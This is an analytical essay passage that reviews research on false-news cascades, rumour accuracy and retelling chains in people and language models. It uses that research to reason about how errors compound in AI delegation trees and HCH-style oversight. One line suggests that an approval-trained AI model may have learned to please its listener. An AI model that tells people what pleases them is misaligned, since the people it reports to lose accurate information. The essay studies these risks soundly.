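Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, traced disputed claims on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. They took verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, which agreed with one another 95–98% of the time. Then they looked for tweets that somebody had replied to with a link to a fact-check, and collected all the retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades, containing more than 4.5 million tweets by some 3 million people. A cascade here is the tree of retweets that grows from one original tweet. Unlike an informational cascade, it doesn't imply that anybody ignored their own evidence.

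False stories spread further and faster than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of retweet cascades carrying false stories routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. No true story travelled more than ten retweets from its source, but some false ones travelled more than nineteen.

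People who spread false stories tended to have fewer followers, tweet less and be newer to Twitter than people who spread true ones, so these traits don't explain the gap. Bots don't explain it either. Vosoughi and colleagues removed suspected bots before their main analysis. Adding them back sped up true and false stories by about the same amount, and a second bot-detection program led to the same conclusions. The difference therefore came from human choices, although the study doesn't show how many of those people believed what they passed on.

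After allowing for the original poster's followers, activity and account age, the researchers estimated that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. If a merge chose between one false story and one true one in the same proportion, w would be 1.7 and the merge would choose the false story 63% of the time. With two answers per merge, false answers that started at 1% of the total would reach about 9% after ten layers. The comparison is loose because someone on Twitter can retweet both stories or neither.

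Vosoughi and colleagues thought novelty might be part of the reason. They took about 5,000 people who had retweeted rumours and sampled the tweets each had seen in the previous 60 days. A program sorted the tweets by topic and measured how much each rumour differed from those its reader had seen. False rumours differed more than true ones. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The researchers did not claim that novelty caused the retweets, which would take an experiment to show.

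### Same size, same shape

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the same data and compared true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people. Almost all the differences in shape disappeared. The long retweet chains therefore do not show that false news travels from person to person while true news depends on large accounts that broadcast to many followers at once.

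Matching on size doesn't make all cascades look alike, so it doesn't explain this similarity. When Juul and Ugander matched cascades of videos, images, news and petitions by size, the differences in shape remained.

A simple calculation shows how one small difference could produce all the others. Suppose each person who shares a story leads, on average, R others to share it. If R is below 1, the expected number of people who share it d steps from the source is R^d, and the expected size of the whole cascade is

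1/(1−R).

Suppose R, the average number of new sharers each sharer produces, is 0.5 for a true story and 70% higher, or 0.85, for a false one. These values are invented for illustration. The average cascade grows from 2 people to about 6.7. Ten steps out, the expected number of sharers is about 200 times as large for the false story, because 1.7^10 is about 200. A modest advantage at each step therefore produces far more long chains, even though both stories spread by the same process. Selection in a deep delegation tree compounds in the same way.

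After matching, people were still more likely to pass on a false story than a true one when they met it. This is a persuasive advantage, so the reanalysis makes the study more relevant to delegation trees, where everyone's answers pass through the same merges. In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander concluded that platforms should try to make false news less infectious, because flagging long chains or restricting large accounts would slow true and false news equally. He cited work by psychologists in which encouraging people to consider accuracy before sharing reduced the spread of false news but not of real news.

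The shapes of these cascades are somewhat uncertain. Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster and doesn't show who saw it from whom, so researchers have to reconstruct the chains. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error increases as a cascade grows. The figures for depth therefore call for more caution than the figures for size, which need only a count of the people involved.

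### Which stories get checked

A more serious problem is that fact-checkers don't choose claims at random. They may check a false story because it is already spreading, while a dull one goes unnoticed and never enters the data. If so, the false stories in the sample spread more readily than false stories in general. Much true news is missing too, since fact-checkers have no reason to investigate an undisputed election result. The study therefore compares true and false claims only among those that were disputed, and its results may not hold for news as a whole.

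Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ran a rumour-detecting program on 3 million English-language tweets from 2016 and had three students investigate the rumours it found, excluding any that the fact-checking organisations had covered. The students agreed on the verdict for 90% of the 13,240 cascades, and among these the false stories again spread further and faster. This makes it much less likely that the fact-checkers' choices produced the result. But a program that looks for rumours will also miss claims that attract little attention.

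*Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study of Facebook, found a difference in the opposite direction. It used publicly shared photos on which somebody had commented with a link to Snopes, a website that investigates rumours. It estimated that true rumours received an average of 163 shares per upload, compared with 108 for false ones. But people uploaded false rumours more often, so about 62% of the cascades were false and 9% true, with the rest mixed or undecided.

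If shares per upload were a fair measure, w would be about 0.66. However, pages, which organisations and public figures use to address their followers, started 63% of the true cascades and 49% of the false ones. True rumours may have spread more because they started with larger audiences. Vosoughi and colleagues thought the Facebook result was important but not definitive, partly because it covered fewer rumours and came before what they saw as a rise in false news after 2013. Their own estimate accounts for how many followers the first poster had, so it is better evidence about how readers choose. Still, the disagreement between the two results is a good reason not to treat 1.7 as a fixed value for human behaviour.

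### Corrections that reached too few people

Friggeri and colleagues also found that people were 4.4 times as likely to delete their copy of a false rumour if a friend had corrected it by commenting with a Snopes link. The deletions often came soon after the comment, which suggests that people were reacting to it, although the study was not an experiment.

Sharing of a rumour dipped briefly after a comment linked to the fact-checking site Snopes, then went on much as before, and 52% of reshares of false rumours came after the first such link. One false rumour claimed that a two-way mirror shows no gap between an object and its reflection. People shared it more than 140,000 times, although 1,346 comments linked to Snopes. A correction under one copy did not correct the others, and many readers probably never saw it.

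A correction attached to the post itself seems to work better. Community notes are user-written corrections that the platform shows with the post. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compared posts that received a note with an estimate, built from other posts, of how they would have spread without one. The notes greatly reduced engagement. The closest equivalent in a delegation tree would be an objection that goes up with the answer instead of staying with whoever raised it.

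Corrections also had to compete for attention. In 2011 a hoax claimed that Facebook would start charging users unless they reposted the message. Users posted it about 12.7 million times. They copied plain warnings that it was a hoax only about 5,000 times, but copied the three most popular parodies 8.6 million times, presumably because the parodies were funnier.

Another message claimed that a month with five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays comes only once every 823 years, and promised money to anyone who passed it on. Such a month comes about once a year. Some people changed the month as they copied the text by hand, and in both 2010 and 2011 the version with the right month became the most popular, but the 823-year claim stayed in every time. Selection seems to have corrected only the part that readers could easily check, since anyone can look up the month on a calendar but few people would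 work out how often the pattern occurs.

In 2013 a photo of the message with the wrong month spread to more than a million people's pages. Friggeri and colleagues suggested this might have happened because photos are hard to edit, but acknowledged it could be a coincidence.

### Rumours that stayed accurate

During the Second World War, the sociologist Theodore Caplow studied informal communication among American soldiers in the South Pacific. According to Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, Caplow found that many rumours became more accurate as they spread. Soldiers tried to check what they heard and dropped details that officers denied. Rumours also travelled along a few regular paths, and men who proved unreliable tended to lose their place in them.

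Caplow also noticed that a soldier usually heard the same rumour more than once, which tended to remove differences between versions. Repetition could just as easily have led soldiers to agree on a false version if nobody had been able to ask an officer.

Workplace rumours have a similarly good record. The psychologist Nicholas DiFonzo writes in his encyclopedia entry *Rumors* that established office grapevines tend to be accurate, whereas rumours after natural disasters tend to be false. He and a fellow psychologist, Prashant Bordia, found most workplace rumours to be 95% accurate, according to Rochester Institute of Technology's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*.

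The 95% figure deserves some suspicion because it comes from surveys and interviews in which employees and public relations professionals described rumours from their own experience. *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2002) surveyed senior communications executives at large companies and heads of public relations firms. People may well remember a rumour about layoffs better if the layoffs happened. It seems safer to conclude only that office rumours are often right.

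A false rumour can also spread without being distorted. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a made-up rumour about stolen exam papers in a girls' school. It spread without any sign of distortion, although laboratory studies of retelling had led them to expect some. The experiment is evidence that a message can drift little when people care about it, but not that they can tell whether it is true.

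### What helped people get it right

Bordia and DiFonzo (2013), in *Rumors during organizational change*, attribute much of the difference to people's reasons for talking. People who want the facts are more likely to ask questions and admit doubt, with phrases like "I'm not sure about this, but I've heard". People who want to please a listener, or to feel better about their own group, may drop the doubt and state the rumour as fact. In one experiment, students were more willing to pass on a rumour that their school would rise in the rankings than one that it would fall.

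Employees often have a strong reason to want the facts, because the rumours concern their own jobs. They also keep working with the same colleagues, so anyone who repeatedly brings false news loses credibility. In a study of a company division that cut half its staff, employees who trusted management tended to spread rumours when they were anxious or uncertain. Those who distrusted management spread rumours whether or not they felt that way, which Bordia and DiFonzo took as a sign that they had motives other than finding the facts.

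Having a lot at stake isn't enough, though. A week after floods in 1955, people fled Port Jervis, New York, because of a rumour that a dam was about to break, and some took it on themselves to warn anyone within range. Bordia and DiFonzo note that people will act on rumours they don't believe, to be safe. The note telling the mayor to evacuate the valley could travel up her delegation tree in the same way. Shibutani concluded that people judge rumours critically when excitement is mild but much less so in a catastrophe, and that when they are bored, they pass on stories they don't believe at all because the stories are entertaining.

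In Time's *Q&A* on gossip, DiFonzo said that a rumour has a fair chance of becoming accurate if people with diverse opinions discuss it actively, and less chance if it stays among like-minded people. In an extreme case, prisoners in one study passed around rumours about who was informing on them until they reached a consensus, then demanded that everyone accept it.

None of these studies shows how much each condition matters by itself. Caplow's soldiers had a stake in the truth, regular companions, and officers to ask, all at once. The ability to check seems the most important, because a sincere and careful person who can't check a claim has little to go on except how plausible it sounds. German soldiers who invaded Belgium in the First World War came to believe that Catholic priests were urging people to murder them. According to Shibutani, this was an honest attempt to explain unexpected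 resistance, based on what the soldiers already believed about an earlier war.

### How a delegation tree compares

The nodes of a delegation tree have better reasons for passing things on than most people on social media. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that people share news for much the same social reasons that they gossip, often without caring much whether it is true. The mayor's middle readers share notes because she has asked them a question and they want to give her the right answer. The psychologists' reminders about accuracy were meant to encourage the same motive. In HCH, nobody has a colleague to impress or a rival group to insult. An AI model trained to win people's approval is more worrying, since it may have learned to please its listener.

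Novelty still appeals to readers with good motives. A reader who wants to help the mayor will look for something new to tell her, and a surprising note seems more useful than a familiar one. The warning about the spillway gates is surprising because it is wrong, but a middle reader who knows little about dams can't easily tell it from an important discovery. So w could be above 1 even in a tree where everybody wants the truth, though there is no reason to expect exactly Twitter's 1.7.

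Delegation trees also lack much of the repeated contact that seems to keep a grapevine accurate. A subagent often writes one report and then stops, so it has no reputation to lose. A designer could record which helpers had been reliable, but that requires finding out whether their answers were right, and the mayor may not learn for years whether she repaired the right part of the dam. HCH is also about as like-minded as a group can be, since its members are all copies of the same person.

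Delegation trees differ most in how much access their agents have to the source. An agent that can run the program it is judging is much like Caplow's soldiers, who could ask an officer. The mayor's middle readers are closer to the German soldiers in Belgium, who had to rely on what seemed plausible.

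## Telephone-game experiments with people

Researchers studying a real rumour rarely have every version that people told one another. In a laboratory, they can record every version by running a relay chain, in which only the first person sees the original text. Psychologists call this method serial reproduction.

*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* credits the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett with making telephone-game experiments popular. In *Remembering* (1932), Bartlett described how British participants passed on a Native American story and gradually changed it to suit their own ideas of how a story should go, for example by turning canoes into boats.

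Gordon Allport and Leo Postman used relay chains to study rumours in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), and named three kinds of change. In *levelling*, the message loses details and becomes shorter. In *sharpening*, the remaining details become more prominent. In *assimilation*, people reshape the message to fit what they already expect or believe. One of their pictures showed a white man on a train holding a razor while talking to a Black man, and in some chains the retellings put the razor in the Black man's hand.

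Suppose the note about seepage passed through a line of ten people. Levelling would remove the six years and the silted drains. Sharpening would make the seepage the whole message. Assimilation might then turn the seepage into a crack, because people expect a dangerous dam to have one.

### Facts disappear and worry survives

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. That person then discussed triclosan with the second for as long as they liked, the second discussed it with the third, and so on.

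The researchers tracked 61 pieces of information. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 of them. Thirteen of those reached the next person, and three reached the end in distorted form. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. After the first two steps, each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each retelling, regardless of the kind of information.

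Different chains kept different facts from the same six articles. On average, 53% of the pieces of information in one chain's message were missing from another's at the first position, and 87% were missing by the tenth. One chain ended up focused on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on damage to the environment.

Moussaïd and colleagues also counted the sentences that made triclosan sound dangerous or safe. Both kinds became rarer, but the alarming ones lasted longer. Their fitted curves imply that about 24% of the alarming statements remained by the tenth person, compared with 11% of the reassuring ones. If a message began with equal numbers of each, 69% of those left would therefore be alarming.

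Some of this change reflected the tellers' own opinions. People who thought triclosan was riskier tended to drop more of the reassuring statements and keep more of the alarming ones. The correlation was weak, at 0.25, and the researchers measured these opinions after the conversations, so what people had just heard may have influenced their answers. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reused the same articles and found less amplification in people under stress, so amplification doesn't seem to require panic.

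The message also changed the listener's opinion. Let α₀ be how risky someone thought such chemicals were beforehand, on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ the share of alarming statements in what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues modelled the new opinion as

α = α₀ + s(σ − α₀),

and estimated s at 0.45. Someone who started at 0.4 and heard a message that was 80% alarming would move to 0.58.

They then simulated longer chains in which each person's opinion shifts by this rule and each person distorts the message towards their own opinion. If everybody starts out worried, a balanced message soon becomes alarming. Eventually it has no effect on anyone, because it matches what they already think. A message that starts out opposed to a group's view can even end up strengthening that view.

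The effect was strongest when everybody in the chain began with the same opinion, which is a bad sign for HCH. If a path through the tree of copies is long enough, the person at the top might get their own initial opinion back, apparently confirmed by everyone below. However, this result comes from a simulation, and the real chains were short and contained people with varied opinions.

*The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) shows that the mayor can't cancel out such a bias by listening to many chains if the chains are long enough and she is at all unsure how likely each kind of mistake is. Suppose each person turns "safe" into "unsafe" 3% of the time, and "unsafe" into "safe" 2% of the time. If the dam is unsafe, 63% of chains of 50 people will end with "unsafe". But if the first error rate is 4% instead, 64% of the chains will end with "unsafe" when the dam is safe.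 Unless she knows the error rates precisely, she can't tell whether the dam is safe, even from a thousand chains.

The same paper considers what happens if people pass on one kind of message more often than the other. The mayor then has an extra clue, because the number of messages that reach her also depends on the truth. In long chains, this clue isn't enough either.

### Showing somebody the original again

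One possible remedy is to let someone further along the chain read the original text. Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested this in *Bad News Has Wings* with 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles that together gave a balanced account, then wrote a message to the second person, who wrote one to the third, and so on up to the fifth.

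The researchers split each chain in two at the sixth position. One person read only the fifth person's message, while another read that message and the original articles. Each branch then continued for two more people.

The articles made the sixth person's message more accurate. People who read them distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% for people who didn't, and the readers also added far more new material. But the articles didn't restore the balance in the chains about nuclear energy, where messages had become more negative as they were passed along. The sixth person's message was still clearly more negative than the first person's, with or without the articles. The food additive chains had no clear trend for the articles to correct.

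Jagiello and Hills concluded that showing people the original did nothing to reduce the bias. That conclusion is too strong, because they had only seven chains on nuclear energy. The difference between the two branches wasn't statistically significant, but the results are compatible with a modest improvement. They also show that any improvement fell well short of a full correction.

The most informative comparison is between the first person and the informed sixth person. Both read the same articles, but the sixth had also read a slanted message about them. Jagiello and Hills suggest that people give more weight to a message from a peer, then pick out the facts in the articles that support it. If this is right, someone checking a note against its source might do better to read the source first, although the experiment didn't vary the reading order.

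Suppose the middle reader in the mayor's tree gets the engineers' pages along with the note about the spillway gates. He might correct a wrong date or measurement and still send up a note about the gates, because he read the pages with the gates already in mind. Knowing the subject would help him somewhat. In the experiment, people who knew more about the topic wrote less negative messages, and the messages they read changed their opinions less.

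### Summaries of summaries

People in a delegation tree have to shorten what they read as well as retell it. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, designed an experiment to separate the distortion caused by each. They took the roughly 2,000-character abstracts of 16 well-known medical papers. One online worker shortened an abstract to 1,000 characters, another shortened that summary to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and finally 64. A control group wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the original abstract. Both groups had to leave things out, so any extra errors in the chains came from the retelling.

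The researchers produced eight summaries of each abstract at each length, in both conditions. Workers then judged whether each summary fully captured a given fact, captured its essence, omitted it or contradicted it.

Retelling did the most damage to the most important facts. Summaries from the chains gave a paper's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. Accuracy also fell sharply for what the study had measured, but less for peripheral details, such as how long the study lasted. In the 64-character summaries from the chains, details about the participants made up 29% of the correctly preserved facts, and conclusions made up 4%. In the direct summaries, the figures were 14% and 13%.

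One of the papers found that coffee drinkers were more likely to die during the study, but less likely once the researchers adjusted for smoking. As the summaries became shorter, the distinction between these two results became harder to follow, and the last summary in one chain contradicted the paper's conclusion. Nobody in that chain had a reason to mislead or access to a better summary.

Words also survived better than meanings. The longer a key phrase had lasted in a chain, the more likely it was to survive the next step, whereas facts became less likely to survive. This pattern could easily produce the false note about the dam. If a bottom reader writes that the town scrapped the spillway gates after they jammed in a flood, "spillway gates", "jammed" and "flood" may all reach the mayor without "scrapped".

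Workers who did well on a quiz about the topic lost significantly fewer facts than those who did badly when summarising an original abstract, but the quiz score made no significant difference among workers summarising somebody else's summary. This suggests putting experts at the bottom of a delegation tree, where they can read the source, because an expert in the middle can't restore a conclusion that an earlier summary left out.

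Retelling wasn't always harmful. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that people who worked from the best of the eight summaries at each step preserved most kinds of fact as well as people who worked from the original, and sometimes better. This is presumably because a clear short text is easier to summarise than a technical abstract. The main exceptions were the conclusion and the basic description of the treatment. So a merge that reliably picked the best summary could undo some of the damage. But the researchers identified the best summary by comparing it with facts from the original abstract, which a middle reader usually doesn't have.

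A message can also mislead without anyone distorting it. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* describes a fishing game in which each player left advice for the next. In one version, the best bait changed between turns, but players often recommended a particular bait anyway. Their advice was honest, since that bait had worked throughout their own turn. The chains of players in this version failed to improve over six generations.

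### Attractors and faithful copies

A chain of ten people can lose most of the facts about triclosan, yet people still know the story of Cinderella after many more retellings. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) compares two explanations of how culture stays stable.

One way something becomes common is through selection between faithful copies. Parents usually choose an existing name for a baby and copy it exactly, so a name becomes common because people prefer it to the alternatives.

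The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that people mostly reconstruct culture rather than copy it exactly. Each person who tells Cinderella rebuilds the story from memory, and nearly all of them include the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother, which are easy to remember. These features are cultural attractors, and the story survives because different people's mistakes and repairs lead back to them. Steiner's worry about HCH involves a similar convergence.

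Attractors can be mundane. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which people passed on accounts of everyday events, such as opening a door and sitting down at a table. Along the chain, these became "he went to a restaurant", a phrase that was not in the original. Each person made the same kind of change independently, because they all knew what usually happens in restaurants.

Sperber's colleague Nicolas Claidière helped widen the term "attraction" to cover any cultural change with a consistent direction, including selection. Acerbi and Mesoudi prefer to keep attraction and selection separate. This is more useful for delegation trees because the two lead to different predictions and need different remedies.

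Selection needs variety. In the earlier model, when each merge reads two answers, the share of false answers changes at each layer by

q' − q = q(1−q)(w−1)/(w+1).

If every answer is true, q is 0 and nothing changes, however persuasive a false answer would have been. Now suppose there are no merges, but each retelling turns a true answer into the false one with probability m. The change is then

q' − q = m(1−q),

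which is largest when every answer is still true. If w is 1.5 and m is 2%, retelling produces more new false answers than selection does until false answers make up 10% of the total. A tree might therefore get most of its early errors from drift, with selection becoming the larger cause only later.

Attraction also predicts that messages with different starting points will become more alike, and may end up in a form that none of them had at first. Selection can only favor versions that already exist. If a designer made helpers quote messages word for word, attraction would stop, because nobody would be rebuilding the messages. Selection would continue, and might even become stronger, since the catchiest message would reach every merge undamaged.

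Jagiello and Hills's results give a rough idea of how strong an attractor can be. They estimated that if one person received a message with 10 percentage points more negative content than another person's, the message they passed on would be about 5.7 points more negative. If that held at every step, the difference would shrink to about 0.6 points after five people. The tone of the original would then hardly matter, and what people already knew and feared would determine how negative the final messages were.

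This pull seems to apply to tone more than to facts. The triclosan chains became more alarming on average, while their facts had less and less in common. These chains come close to the data Steiner had wondered about, on how a mood travels in a game of telephone. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* reports that people retold stories with about the original level of surprise, independently of the facts. Mildly surprising stories stayed mildly surprising, so this is faithful copying rather than attraction.

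Feelings seem to survive retelling better than facts do. This matters because Wentworth assumes that whatever makes a message convincing is still there when it reaches the next merge. A note could lose most of its evidence on the way up the tree and still alarm its readers.

A weak bias may need many retellings to show its full effect. *Many Mickles Make a Muckle* presents evidence that gender stereotypes can re-emerge as people pass on descriptions of others. In its first experiment, details that fitted the stereotypes became more common along the chains of retellings, but there was no evidence that they outnumbered contrary details by the end.

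All of this is drift. None of these chains shows selection, because nobody had to choose between rival messages.

### When people choose what to pass on

Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, also criticizes most chain experiments for giving participants no choice about what they receive or transmit. Studying selection requires experiments in which people can turn down a message.

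*Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001) was an early study of which urban legends, unlikely stories told as true, people are willing to pass on. In one experiment, 63 students rated a total of 112 legends. They were more willing to pass on the more plausible ones and, among equally plausible legends, the more disgusting ones. In another, the researchers wrote three versions of each of 12 legends. In the mildest version of one legend, a man notices a dead rat in his drink before he tastes it, while in the most disgusting version he swallows pieces of the rat. Students were most willing to pass on the most disgusting versions. But each student saw only one version of each legend, so they rated versions individually rather than choosing between them.

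Eriksson and Coultas (2014), in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, studied something closer to a merge. They divided retelling into three phases: choosing what to receive, remembering it, and choosing what to transmit. In one experiment, people passed on legends from memory. In another, they chose which material to read and which to pass along. In both, more of the disgusting stories survived further down the chain. People in these relay chains selected for disgust, which had nothing to do with whether the stories were true.

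The advantage of disgust may not be reliable, though. For *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) wrote two versions of each of three short news stories, an ordinary one and one with a single detail changed to make it more negative, disgusting or threatening. He passed the stories along 360 chains of three people, then asked 1,200 other people whether they would share them on social media.

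| Changed detail | Story survived retelling better | People shared it more |
|---|---|---|
| More negative | Yes | Yes |
| More threatening | Yes | No |
| More disgusting | No | No |

When people imagined sharing anonymously, they preferred the less disgusting version. Acerbi suggests that people may find something memorable without being willing to pass it on, perhaps because they care what others will think of them. The study used only one story for each kind of detail, so the differences may also have come from the particular stories.

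*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Legends about social relationships did better than legends about survival when people retold them from memory, but not when people chose what to read or pass on. So the designer of a delegation tree can't assume that an agent merging several reports will also keep a message that survives repeated relaying.

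Choosing whether to share is still easier than a middle reader's task. Acerbi's participants saw the stories one at a time and declined to share most of them. The mayor's middle reader has three notes and must send one up, even if none of them impresses him.

These experiments also varied how disgusting, threatening or social a story was, and participants didn't choose between a true and a false answer to the same question, so the results can't provide a value for w. But they do suggest that a threat, such as the warning about the gates, may survive the middle reader's rewriting better than a dull fact about drains, yet be no more likely to be the note he picks.

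## Chains of language models that rewrite one another

When AI agents form a delegation tree, models do the rewriting that people did in the telephone-game experiments. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested whether a model retelling a story would keep the same things people do. They took stories from five earlier experiments with people and asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to shorten each one, then shorten its own summary, and then shorten the result. They ran five chains per experiment.

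In its summaries, ChatGPT kept more of the details that were negative, social, threatening or consistent with gender stereotypes. When summarizing a description of a running shoe, it tended to keep a warning about sprained ankles and drop a remark that the fabric might smell. When a story was ambiguous, for example about whether a man was helping an old woman with her bag or stealing it, ChatGPT mostly chose the more negative reading.

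The researchers suggested that the model had picked up these preferences from its human-written training text. Most of the change came in the first summary, so three steps with one early model provide little evidence of where a text would end up after more retellings.

### Where retold texts end up

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains using six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3. Each chain began with one of 20 human-written texts. Every model in a chain followed the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it.

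Programs measured four properties of the text at each step. Toxicity was the estimated probability that a reader would find the text rude or disrespectful. Positivity ran from −1 to 1. Difficulty was roughly the number of years of schooling a reader would need, estimated from sentence length and the share of hard words. Length was the number of characters.

To look for attractors, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

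final = I + s × initial.

Here s is the share of any initial difference that remains at the end. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed value, I/(1−s). They called this value the attractor's position and 1−s its strength. Suppose that for difficulty, measured in years of schooling, I is 8 and s is 0.2. A text that starts at 20 ends at 12, one that starts at 5 ends at 9, and one that starts at 10 stays there. The attractor is at 10 and its strength is 0.8.

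Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. The pull was strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost zero. Among the tasks, it was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. This makes sense, because a model that has to stay close to a text has less room to follow its own tendencies. In a further test with one of the Llama models, more randomness in word choice strengthened the pull for the two more constrained tasks, rephrasing and taking inspiration, but not for continuing a text.

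Strength measures how much of the starting text's influence has disappeared, not how closely the final texts agree. If the final texts were unrelated to the originals but varied widely, s would be 0 and the attractor would still appear to have full strength. With both Llama models, positivity gathered around two values instead of one, so the calculated attractor may lie between them, where there are few texts.

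Fifty steps is also far deeper than any current delegation tree. If an attractor has a strength of 0.9 after 50 steps and reduces differences by the same proportion at each step, about 79% of an initial difference remains after five steps. But testing only one step can still mislead a designer. When the models were asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than the smaller Llama at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic.

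### Facts lost in translation

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back for 100 rounds. To measure how well the facts were preserved, they had another model split each new version into small claims and check them against the original.

In one chain that went through Thai, the original said that a lorry driver had to pay a fine after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had received a $50,000 fine after a large rock fell off it. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. The figure of 50,000 remained, but it changed from the value of a car in pounds to a fine in dollars, and then to compensation. When people summarised medical papers, key words also remained after their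 meaning had been lost.

Accuracy fell much faster through Thai than through French. On news articles, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy score, measured from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.004 per round through French and 0.018 through Thai. Mistral-7B's fell by 0.007 and 0.038. These can't be steady rates, since losing 0.038 per round would bring even a perfect score to zero within 27 rounds. In the hardest version, two models shared the work and each round passed through four languages. Only 5.4% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds, and 4% did after 100, so nearly all the loss happened in the first ten rounds.

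The score is the share of a version's claims that the original supports. A version that omits half the facts but adds no unsupported claims still gets a perfect score, so these figures measure distortion but not omission.

Llama preserved facts better at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. With the temperature close to zero, its accuracy slipped in the first two rounds of translation into French and back, then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. Presumably a model with little randomness soon reaches a wording that stays the same when translated into French and back. A more restrictive prompt also preserved more facts. Both tests used only 30 articles.

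Mixing models didn't help much. In chains that translated through French, Llama and Mistral together did worse than either alone. In chains that translated through Thai, they did better than Mistral but worse than Llama. Different models can catch one another's mistakes at a merge, where there are several answers to compare, but in a relay chain the better model only receives the weaker one's errors.

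These were small models, with seven to nine billion parameters. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had a much stronger model pass on a complete briefing of twelve facts. After six handovers, at least 97.3% of the facts remained, whatever the message format, compared with 61–82% for a very small model. A capable model can therefore copy well when told to, but agents in a delegation tree usually have to decide what is worth passing on.

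### What a hundred retellings removed

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) told Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent, leaving the model to decide which parts those were. The next agent received the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They repeated every chain 100 times.

One text was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. On average, about nine of the 26 details the researchers tracked survived, in a final text of roughly 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, and the cost usually did. Fewer than a quarter of the percentages, quotations and hedges survived, and half of the hedges disappeared at the first step. In the original, a councillor who had voted against the plan argued that the budget was likely to increase. Only 1% of readers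 of the final versions could say who had opposed the plan.

A second study used ten short texts about the effect of artificial sweeteners on weight. Some called the effect speculative, while others called it a biological certainty. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps they all scored around 4.4, as the cautious texts had become more assertive and the emphatic ones less so.

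A moderately sure tone is an unusually clear attractor, and this is a problem for anyone reading the final message. Suppose one of the mayor's readers writes that the gates might conceivably jam, and another writes that measurements prove the seepage is rising. After enough rewriting, both notes will sound moderately sure, and the mayor will be unable to tell the guess from the measurement by the wording.

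The chains also muted emotion. On a seven-point scale, the emotional intensity of an ecstatic post about a new job, written partly in capitals, fell from 6.75 to 3.65. An excited post fell from 5.05 to 1.50, lower than a post that had been mild from the start. When the researchers combined five such posts into one text, the strongest emotion in it fell from 6.85 to 2.51, so being the most intense gave a post no advantage.

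Posts often kept the same kind of emotion even when it weakened. After 100 steps, 96% of anxious posts still read as anxious and 94% of angry ones as angry, but only 4% of disgusted ones still read as disgusted. When the model then rewrote the final text for a human reader, only 27% of the anxious posts still read as anxious, and more than half had become hopeful. A true warning that the dam was about to fail might therefore pass through many agents as a warning and become reassurance in the final message to the mayor.

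People who read the final version of the library story answered 42% of factual questions about it correctly, compared with 81% for those who read the original. But readers found the final versions of both the cautious and the emphatic sweetener texts more credible than the originals, by 0.6 and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. They also thought the level of confidence was more appropriate in the final versions.

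### Duller falsehoods and weaker evidence

The muting counts against part of Wentworth's argument, which assumes that whatever makes a message convincing survives being passed on. If the note about the spillway gates wins because it is alarming, and each agent tones it down, its advantage should shrink on the way up. Suppose w is 1.5 at the first merge, and each rewriting halves the amount by which it exceeds 1. It would then be 1.25 at the second merge and 1.125 at the third. With very many answers per merge, the odds of a false answer would rise by a factor of at most

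1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × … ≈ 2.4,

however deep the tree. False answers that started at 1% would level off at about 2.4%. With a constant w of 1.5, they would reach 37% after ten layers.

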